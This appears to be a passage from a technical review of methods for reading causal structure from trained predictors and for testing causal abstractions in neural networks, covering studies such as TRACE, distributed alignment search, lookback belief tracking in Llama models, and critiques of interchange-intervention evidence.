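Math and Lienhart call the random replacements simulated interventions, but these replacements change the network's input, not the car. Changing the input is equivalent to changing the car only if the log contains every common cause, which the method assumes. If an unlogged weak battery triggers a camera fault and then a radar fault, the camera fault will predict the radar fault, and TRACE will draw an arrow between them even though replacing the camera won't fix the radar.

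On synthetic logs with 1,000 types of event, TRACE had an F1 score of 0.91. A Granger-style test on the same network scored 0.69, and attention weights from a separate network scored 0.50. The answer key may have favoured TRACE, because the researchers built it by randomising events and measuring how much later probabilities changed, which is close to what TRACE estimates.

The TRACE paper also proves that better prediction tightens a bound on the causal error, but the bound is too loose to explain these results, so the case for TRACE rests on its experiments. If the network's predictions are off by 0.05 nats (a unit of information), the bound is about 1.14, while the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 0.69. The prediction error would have to fall to about 0.002 nats before the theorem guaranteed even the strongest possible arrow. In practice, the method worked with far less accurate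 networks, and the best threshold in one test was about 0.000014.

None of those experiments includes a lasting hidden cause. Math and Lienhart tested for hidden confounding by replacing random events in the log with noise or deleting them. Precision stayed above 0.8 with 40% of the events replaced, so the method tolerates a noisy log well. But if no car ever logged a weak battery, that cause would be missing from the training data too, and its effects would be systematic rather than random.

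For real cars, which have about 29,100 types of event, nobody has a true graph to compare the results with. Math and Lienhart advise treating the results as hypotheses for experts to check. The title of the ICML 2026 workshop version, *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, leaves out that caution (Math and Lienhart, 2026). Its abstract mentions the car logs in the same sentence as a lead of over 20 F1 points, but in the original paper that lead comes only from synthetic data.

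### A causal readout that failed its controls

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, started with an encouraging result and then tried to break it. They had trained Mamba, a sequence network that works differently from a transformer, to forecast several series at once. They then calculated

S = |W_out W_in|

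where W_in holds the weights that turn the current values into the network's internal numbers, and W_out holds those that turn internal numbers into forecasts. They read each entry of S as the strength of the arrow from one variable to another. The calculation ignores everything the network does between the two sets of weights, yet it seemed to recover the right graphs. Adding interventional data also seemed to help the network more than it helped Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. This held in all 12 set-ups, with p below 0.00001.

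The graphs were scored by AUROC, the chance that a real arrow gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A plain linear network matched or outperformed Mamba on all six synthetic datasets. On one chaotic system with three variables, the linear network scored 0.94 and Mamba 0.52. For a linear network, S is a table of regression coefficients, so the apparent discovery required only regression.

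The network recovered the graph better than the best carefully tuned standard regression in only 6 of 48 runs, and it never forecast better. On Lorenz-96, a simulated weather-like system whose equations give the true graph, PCMCI scored 0.986, a two-variable Granger test 0.979, Lasso 0.974 and Mamba 0.722. PCMCI+, a newer classical method, scored lowest at 0.669.

The benefit of interventional data had several sources. One was dataset size, because the original comparison had added the interventional records to the observational ones. Lade and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of the effect to this difference in size. The network's own gain was only 0.03 to 0.05 over an observational dataset of the same size. They had earlier increased the number of repeat runs from 5 to 20, which lowered the p-value but couldn't reveal the problem, because every run had the same difference in size.

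The network's advantage also depended on the type of intervention. The original experiments replaced a variable with a new random number at every step. When the researchers instead held it constant, as in a standard do(X = c), the network's average advantage over Lasso shrank to 0.002 and was significant in only 3 of 12 set-ups. They conclude that random forcing had harmed mainly Lasso. Lasso fits a separate equation to each variable, including the one replaced with noise, while the network's shared weights limited the harm.

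That explanation fits Lasso's losses, but random forcing is a sound kind of experiment, much like a trial that assigns a supplement by coin toss. Holding a variable at one value, by contrast, provides little information about its effect at other values. Part of the remaining gain could therefore reflect real causal information. That gain still wouldn't be evidence for the network, because the two-variable Granger test improved as much or more on the same data, including a gain of 0.095 with 30 variables.

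The network still had a few narrow advantages, such as a better graph in one set-up with mildly nonlinear data, but Lade and colleagues don't recommend it for causal discovery.

### How the answer key reversed a ranking

The same study includes real climate data, for which the "true" graph came from published research. The first version of that graph included arrows in both directions between two indices, ENSO and SOI. These measure the same El Niño signal with opposite signs, so neither causes the other. Any method that detects strong correlations could find both arrows without distinguishing cause from correlation. The table shows AUROC before and after the researchers corrected the graph.

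| Method | Original key, 6 arrows | Corrected key, 3 arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable Granger test | 0.819 | 0.605 |
| Network with several time lags | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Lasso | 0.799 | 0.630 |
| Mamba | 0.792 | 0.864 |
| PCMCI | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Ridge regression | 0.729 | 0.617 |

The Granger test fell from first to last and Mamba rose from fourth to first, but neither ranking means much because the scores rest on so few comparisons. Six variables allow 30 arrows, so with three real ones there are only 3 × 27 = 81 comparisons between a real arrow and an absent one. The Granger test got 49 right and Lasso got 51. The scores also imply that the two ENSO–SOI arrows are wrong answers in the corrected key, so methods that had gained points for them now lost points. A third arrow must also have been removed, since the key went from six arrows to three, but Lade and colleagues don't say which.

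### Controls in the positive studies

The failed readout used weights, so its failure doesn't refute the work on gradients, attention or TRACE. But the same alternative explanations apply to that work, and the three studies differ in how many of those explanations they tested.

| Control | Attention | Gradients | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known graph | No, only with legal moves | Yes, in simulations | Yes for synthetic logs, no for cars |
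| Same readout from a simpler predictor | No | Yes, and it often did as well | No |
| Classical causal methods on the same data | No | Yes | No |
| Hidden common causes | Allowed for but not tested | Tested, but the quota obscures the result | Only random noise and deletions |

None of the three papers claims that interventional data improves its graphs, so they did not need to match dataset sizes or compare types of intervention.

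The work on gradients has the best controls. They support the limited conclusion that, when the records include the common causes, a flexible forecaster, not necessarily a transformer, can recover a nonlinear graph that some classical methods miss.

Math and Lienhart left out classical methods because they consider them unsuitable for single sequences with thousands of event types, but that doesn't explain why they didn't include a simpler predictor. Their synthetic logs came from a formula that adds up a weight for each recent event and converts the totals into probabilities. A linear model of the same form could estimate those weights directly, and might match TRACE without a transformer. For the car logs, a more direct test would be to repair the fault that the graph shows as the cause and see whether the later faults stop.

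## Swapping internal states to test for a causal algorithm

Researchers can test a hypothesis about how a network works by overwriting some of its activations and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This is a more direct test than reading a graph from the network's weights or attention, which leaves its internal states unchanged.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know every low-level cause inside a network, because a known equation determines each activation. The network is in effect a noise-free SCM with a huge number of variables that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers want to know whether a much simpler causal model, with variables a person can name, describes the same process.

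### Adding three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test whether a network implements a particular causal algorithm. They write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, choose the activations that might hold each of the algorithm's variables, and then run interchange interventions.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the chosen activations, then runs it on the base with the same activations replaced by the recorded ones. The researcher also makes the matching swap in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

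Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The base is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7), which gives 16. If the chosen activations hold S, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 but leaves c at 3, so the output should be 12. Other possibilities give other outputs:

| What the swapped activations hold | Output after the swap |
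|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + c | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

These networks all add correctly, so their ordinary answers can't distinguish them. Swapping internal states can, but only if the inputs are well chosen. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6) as the source, but with that source a network that first computes b + c would also output 12. Using (4, 5, 7) instead still wouldn't distinguish a network that first computes b + c from one that first computes a + c, so a researcher needs to test many pairs of base and source inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million such pairs.

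The chosen activations may also contain a copy of c, which a probe might find. But if the output after the swap is 12, the network took c from somewhere else.

Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### What a partial match means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They first trained it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet combined them. By layer 11, they could swap only the total.

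None of the partial sums fully matched the layers in between. The best match was a + b, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use a but not c when it processes b. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, with no clear transition between stages of the sum.

They also point out that an accuracy of 70% could mean that the network follows the algorithm on most inputs, or that it does something quite different that often gives the same output. They therefore divide the inputs into groups and match each group to its own algorithm. On a second task, evaluating short true-or-false expressions, one combination of algorithms covered 88% of the inputs with no failed swaps, while each algorithm alone covered less than half.

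That comparison favors the combined algorithms, because the procedure forms the groups based on which swaps succeeded. Better evidence would be a rule that specifies in advance which method the network uses for which inputs, such as one for small numbers and another for large ones, and that holds up on inputs the researchers didn't use to find it.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. In GPT-2, the hypothesis that some activations hold the total of the three numbers passed every test at every layer, including early layers where the network hadn't added anything yet. The swap copied all three numbers over from the source, so the network went on to produce the source's total. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it doesn't show how the network adds.

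### Variables spread across many units

The activations that hold a variable need not be a neat group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two internal units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

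The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

The units h₁ and h₂ each mix the two inputs, so they don't hold p and q separately. A swap can test this, with (p, q) = (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ held p, swapping h₁ would make both inputs true, and the network should output "true". But the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

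The network holds p along a direction that combines h₁ and h₂. The weighted sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals p. If the researcher changes the activations only along that direction, until the weighted sum matches its value in the source, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Then h₁ + h₂ is 1.88, and the network correctly answers "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. It replaces the base activations h_base with

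h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

where each row of R is a direction, at right angles to the others. R h gives the position of the activations along those directions, so the formula swaps these positions and leaves everything else alone. The search starts with arbitrary directions, compares the network's output after each swap with the algorithm's, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed. (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the reverse approach, training the network to fit the algorithm.)

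Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. The best learned directions reached 100% accuracy on the swaps used to learn them, compared with at most 73% when the researchers matched the hypothesised variables to groups of individual units.

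The researchers then checked whether the "first pair matches" state only recorded the objects' identities. If it did, they should have been able to swap one object's identity within that state, but this worked no better than chance. The network had apparently computed whether the pair matched.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model that had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". The hypothesised variable was whether the first word implies the second, and swapping it again reached 100% accuracy. But this time the researchers could also swap one word's identity within the state, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had stored the two words there, and could have worked out the relation between them later. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, just as swapping all three numbers in GPT-2 swaps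 their total.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was far larger than the networks in earlier studies of this kind. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

The table compares four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. For each, it shows the highest interchange intervention accuracy across the layers and text positions tested, and the approximate accuracy with random directions.

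| Hypothesised algorithm | Variable swapped | Highest accuracy | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then the upper | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Check both bounds, then combine the results | The result of each check | 86% | 50% |
| Compare the amount's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range | The midpoint | 70% | 60% |
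| Keep the range as a single item and compare the amount with it at the end | The range | 72% | 60% |

An invented pair of prompts shows how a swap can distinguish these algorithms. The base prompt has a range of $2.00 to $6.00 and an amount of $1.50. The source prompt has a range of $1.30 to $8.55 and an amount of $9.50. The answer to both is no, but the source amount is above its lower bound. If Alpaca checks each bound, copying the result of the source's lower-bound check into the base should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 is already below $6.00. If it instead measures distance from the midpoint, copying the source's midpoint, about $4.93, should leave the answer at no, because $1.50 is more than $2.00 (half the width of the base range) away from it.

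The first two algorithms did much better than the others, and they are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. Alpaca therefore probably compares the amount with each bound. The 90% accuracy is higher than Alpaca's 85% on the task itself because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state for answering.

Wu and colleagues also checked that the directions worked on prompts other than the ones used to find them. Directions learned with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 had an accuracy of 94% on that range and 95% on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. When the researchers changed the answer options in the instruction from "Yes" or "No" to "True" or "False", directions learned with the original wording still had an accuracy of 83%.

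These checks matter because a flexible search can find directions that seem to work even in a network that has learned nothing. In an untrained network of the same design, the directions it found reached 69% accuracy at some positions, about the same as always giving the most common answer. Their accuracy fell to zero on the new prompts.

### How Llama models track beliefs

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models and a more complicated task. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see what the other does, the expected answer is "beer" for Bob and the bottle, and "unknown" for Bob and the cup. Llama-3-70B got 95% of these questions right, and Llama-3.1-405B got 88%.

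The proposed explanation is that the model tracks order by marking Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. It then uses these marks in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model copies a mark to two places in the text. One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may use later. The other, the pointer, sits where the model will use that information. The model's attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves what is stored there.

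A question about Bob and the bottle takes two lookbacks:

1. At the word "beer", the model has stored the marks "first character" and "first object" as an address, next to "first drink". The question supplies the same two marks as a pointer, so the model retrieves "first drink".
2. The model then uses "first drink" as a pointer to find the word "beer".

The second lookback predicts that swapping activations can make the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories. Suppose the base story's drinks are beer and then coffee, and its answer is coffee. The source story has different drinks, and its answer is tea, its first drink. The researchers replace the activations at the end of the base prompt with those from the source. If these activations hold the answer itself, the model should now say "tea". If they hold only "first drink", it should say "beer".

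Llama-3-70B produced "beer" when the researchers swapped activations in layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they swapped them after layer 56. Both results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories. The source story doesn't mention beer, so the model can't have produced "beer" by copying the source's answer. This is strong evidence that the model first determines which drink to name and only later retrieves the word.

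To test the first lookback, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, so that beer became the second drink. They then replaced the activations at each drink in the original story with the same drink's activations from the reordered one, which changed the marks but not the words. As predicted, the model gave the wrong drink, most reliably when the activations were replaced in layers 33 to 38.

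The hypothesis also predicts when a swap should have no effect. The pointer and the address both come from the marks on the characters and objects. Swapping those marks should change the pointer and the address together, so they still match and the answer stays the same. This swap mostly had no effect. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that the address couldn't change, the same swap in layers 20 to 34 made the model give the other drink.

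A third lookback seems to handle sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The researchers tried to change the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink by swapping in activations from a story in which the character could see the other one. Swapping the activations for the sentence about who could see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those for the text after it worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, only swapping both together worked. This fits the idea that the address is in one of these two places and the pointer is in the other. It is less certain what the third lookback retrieves, and the researchers call their account of it speculation.

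They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from another company, and concluded that both use the same mechanism. For these two models, they swapped only the whole state at each position because they lacked the computing power to search for the directions that hold each mark. The evidence about the largest model is therefore less precise.

The mechanism may also be narrower than the word "beliefs" suggests. When a story had three characters, none of the three models consistently answered the questions about who could see whom. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B gave similar results in similar layers, but the directions that held marks like "first drink" were quite different. A monitor that reads the directions found in one set of stories could fail on another.

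### Readable information that the network doesn't use

A probe would have found some of these quantities with much less work, but its results can also suggest an algorithm that the network doesn't follow. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, counting positions from zero on the right. The digit is the remainder when N/B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 100/16 = 6.25, so the digit is 6. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that weren't in the training data.

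Linear probes predicted the quotient N/B^D from the activations at the position of D in the prompt with an R² of 0.96, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D had an R² of only 0.50. A natural interpretation is that the network calculates the quotient at that position and passes it on to the positions that produce the answer.

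Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the answer positions read from D's position with what they would have read in another prompt. For example, a prompt with N = 200 has a quotient of 12.5 and an answer of 12. If the answer positions used the quotient, this replacement should change the network's answer from 6 to 12. In the tests, the network always gave its original answer when the other prompt differed only in N or only in B. When the prompts differed only in D, it switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions were therefore reading D from that position, not the quotient.

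Changing D alone would have been misleading. The quotient also depends on D, so the quotient hypothesis predicts the switch seen in 99.84% of cases. Only the prompts with a different N or B showed that the hypothesis was wrong.

The probes could already read much of the quotient from the networks before training, so it was readable partly because even random layers mix the inputs in ways that a linear probe can use. Training made it somewhat easier to read. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the answer positions combine N, B and D, so those positions might still calculate the quotient themselves.

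Huang and Chang studied a network that counts shapes. In its last layers, the count was easy to read from the activations at the shapes' positions, but the network did not use it there. The middle-layer activations at those positions did affect the answer, even though the count was harder to read from them. The network produces its answer from a separate summary position. Probes could read the count there with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the activations at that position changed the answer only when the swap was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the network was still adding information to the summary position until then.

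Their further tests show that a state can affect the answer without holding the total. They took an image with a rectangle and two squares, and copied the rectangle's middle-layer activations into an image with only the rectangle. If those activations held the total, the answer should have changed from one to three, but it changed to two. This swap counts as a failure under interchange intervention accuracy, although it would pass a test that checked only whether the swap had an effect.

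### What the method depends on

All these tests start from an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first decides what to look for and then looks for where it is in the network. A person can list the obvious algorithms for addition or price ranges, but a network judging whether a drug is safe might use variables that nobody has a name for.

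A failed search doesn't show that the network lacks the algorithm. Wu and colleagues note that their search could miss a variable that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. When a search succeeds, even 100% accuracy doesn't rule out other algorithms that would pass the same test.

The accuracy also applies only to the inputs the researchers tried. Wu and colleagues used price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many mistakes on others. Prakash and colleagues ran their swaps only on stories the model had answered correctly. These choices make sense for finding a mechanism, but they don't show what the models do when they fail, which is often what an inspector most needs to know.

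### Applying the method to causes in the world

The swaps establish causes inside the model. The belief study comes closest to testing reasoning about causes in the world, since what a character sees affects what the character believes. However, the prompt states this rule, so the experiment shows how the model applies a rule it has been given. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's edit to the system ARTQ tested such reasoning more directly, because it added a causal arrow and changed the answer to a counterfactual question. But their network was trained only on artificial text.

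The same method could test a large model on the supplement example. The base prompt would include the records and the statement that exercise leads people to take the supplement, so the correct effect is 0.20. The source prompt would describe a different product, with different numbers, where using the product leads people to exercise. If some activations hold the direction of the causal arrow, copying them from the source run into the base run should change the model's answer to the base prompt to 0.56.

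That result alone would be ambiguous. Simply comparing takers with non-takers also gives 0.56, so a swap that merely disrupted the model's calculation might produce the same answer. Asking what share would take the supplement if everyone were made to exercise would help to rule this out. The answer is 80% with the original arrow, but 50% with the arrow reversed, because exercise then has no effect on supplement-taking. A model that read the share from the records would give 80% in both cases. If the same swap changed the first answer to 0.56 and the second to 50%, that would be much better evidence that the model represents the arrow and uses it.

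## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

More than one algorithm may pass every interchange intervention. Most networks have too many candidate explanations to check, but for very small networks a computer can try a large share of them.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answer 1 if either holds.

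The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a whole circuit. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms and looked for ways to match each one to groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

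These numbers are partly a result of how the researchers count. The 159 placements represent only two algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. XOR is also an easy test to pass because, apart from some random noise, it has only four inputs. These make 16 pairs of base and source, compared with a million pairs for adding three digits. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop after four operations.

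Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the calculation.

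Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For people who do want a single explanation, the researchers doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out.

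Finding a unique explanation matters most when the candidates disagree about something nobody has tested. With XOR, every input has been tested, so all the explanations that fit predict the same answers. A model that gives medical advice will always receive new cases, and two explanations that fit all the old cases may predict different answers for the new ones.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

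Distributed alignment search looks for variables along straight directions in the activations. A network might store a variable in a more complicated way, and the general definition of causal abstraction allows for this. It lets researchers use any reversible function, called an alignment map, to translate activations into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on this map the test is empty, because every algorithm for a task then passes on every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

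- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The addition example from the previous section roughly shows why this works. Suppose a network adds three numbers without computing a + b. Its activations still identify the whole input, so a complicated enough map can calculate a + b from them and put the result in a separate slot, next to a full record of the base input (1, 2, 3). An interchange intervention then puts 9 in the slot. No real input produces a 9 alongside (1, 2, 3), so the map can translate this combination into any activations, including some that make the network output 12. The network only has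 to be able to output 12, because the map does the adding.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave a book to", which should end with "Ann". The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. In untrained language models with random weights, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

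One reply is to test the map on new cases. When the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data, accuracy was low, so the map had apparently learned about particular names. The same check exposed a false match in the Alpaca study's untrained network. This check should be routine, but the new cases have to differ enough from the training data, because the non-linear maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names.

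Another reply, which has some experimental support, is to allow only linear maps. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the name task, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The most complex map was near 100% accurate throughout, even before training began, so its accuracy didn't show what the model had learned. However, researchers have found features that networks store non-linearly, and a linear map could miss them. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a strict limit on the map can exclude real variables, while a loose one can let the map find variables that the model doesn't have. No accepted principle determines where to set the limit.

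Current maps also fall short of what is possible under the theorem. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, one of the three algorithms tested stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example in which a network copies its input x to its output using three units:

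h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input reaches the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally has the same result, because it moves h₁ from 1 to 3 and h₂ from 0 to 2, making the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to activate h₂, and the network itself never uses that pathway.

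Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. Distributed alignment search found a direction in a part of the model that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, by 46.7%. When they removed the portion of the direction that can't affect later layers, the preference fell by only 13.5%. Swapping all the activations in that part of the model slightly strengthened the preference. They also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the weights there with random numbers.

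A second direction, in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results), passed the same checks. Swapping along it cut the preference by 140.7%, so the model then favoured the wrong name on average. Removing the direction's ineffective portion only lowered the cut to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore think that the method can find real variables, but that a successful swap isn't enough to show that it has.

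Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include some of this variation. They also point out that the first GPT-2 swap changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often share a task and that three parts with an effect this size would together change the prediction.

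Wu and colleagues also argue that the check would reject h₃, the one unit in the small network that carries the signal. The output stays the same when h₃ rises by 2 and h₂ falls by 1, so part of the h₃ direction is ineffective. They calculate that removing this part changes the swap's output from 5 to 1.8. But their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling it to its original length, which makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the check flags neither. A network with a single output is too simple to show whether the check works.

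The two groups agree about most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and also found very low accuracy for the first direction (4%) and much higher accuracy in the residual stream (70%). They disagree mainly about what a swap should establish. Whether a pathway is normally active doesn't matter to someone who wants to control the model, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that GPT-2 tracks the names' order in a certain place. The failure of the full swap there is good evidence against that claim.

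In a more recent variant of the problem, a direction combines two features that are both active but unrelated. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular. One direction in its activations separates "man" from "woman", and another controls the verb. A direction that combines them could make "woman" produce "are", as if the model chose verbs by gender. Distributed alignment search found such parasite features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual ones.

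A parasite could also spoil the supplement test proposed at the end of the previous section. If a researcher trains directions to change the answer from 0.20 to 0.56, those directions might combine activations that record which product the prompt mentions with activations that simply push the answer towards 0.56. The second question, about making everyone exercise, protects against this only if the researcher reuses the directions learned on the first question. A parasite that pushes answers towards 0.56 would be unlikely to change 80% to 50% as well.

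Training can also exaggerate the effect of a direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines cases where swapping part of a state changes the output more than swapping the whole state. It proves that the effects of separate parts add up, to a first approximation, so if the whole state shifts the log odds by 4 and one part shifts them by 6, the rest must shift them by about −2. Training that rewards a larger effect selects parts like this. On film reviews, swapping a learned direction in the last state before the output moved a small model's answer three times as far as swapping the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was instead trained to match the effect of changing the whole input.

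Even with Makelov and colleagues' successful direction, swapping the direction alone cut the preference by more (140.7%) than swapping the whole residual stream did (123.6%). Swapping the whole state requires no training, so it's an easy comparison to run for any learned direction.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues think many such disputes arise because researchers don't say exactly what they are trying to measure. They recommend specifying the quantity of interest, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For XOR, that set would include all 159 placements. The table applies their approach to refusal, the example from the first section.

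| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable there | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Does overwriting them change how often the model refuses? | The edit affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new attacks |
| Would a particular edit have made the model refuse one harmful prompt that it answered? | The edit would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on any other |

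If editing a model's activations makes it refuse, that shows only that the edit is sufficient to cause refusal. To test whether those activations are also necessary, a researcher would have to disable them and see whether the model stops refusing.

How specific an explanation must be depends on its use. Steering a model towards politeness may only require finding a group of activations that together represent the concept, while editing a single fact requires separating it from related facts.

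Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would rather judge this kind of work by its success on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if the test has ruled out explanations that would fail there. This objection is fair when someone wants a safety guarantee, but less so for exploratory work, where a method that sometimes works can still be useful.

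### Recovering unknown variables

Swaps test variables that someone has already proposed, while causal representation learning tries to recover such variables from data. Joshi and colleagues explain that researchers in this field assume underlying causal variables produced the data through an unknown function, and study when a learner can reverse that function.

Suppose the underlying variables are a person's hours of exercise, Z, and supplement dose, X, and a network turns them into hundreds of activations. A method that extracts the two numbers −2Z and 3X has recovered the variables "up to permutation and scaling". Permutation means the order is arbitrary, so the method's output doesn't show which number represents exercise. Scaling means the units and, in this example, the sign are arbitrary. But each number depends on only one variable, so a researcher can change one without affecting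 the other.

A method that extracts X + Z and X − Z has kept all the information but mixed the variables. Raising the sum while holding the difference fixed changes both the dose and the exercise. Many training methods can't distinguish this pair from X and Z. For example, an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, can do so equally well with either pair. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features, but this alone doesn't guarantee the right variables.

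The theory usually requires data from several different interventions on the underlying variables to rule out mixtures. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that instead uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers whatever changed, up to permutation and scaling. But it can't separate a text's tone from its topic if the two always change together.

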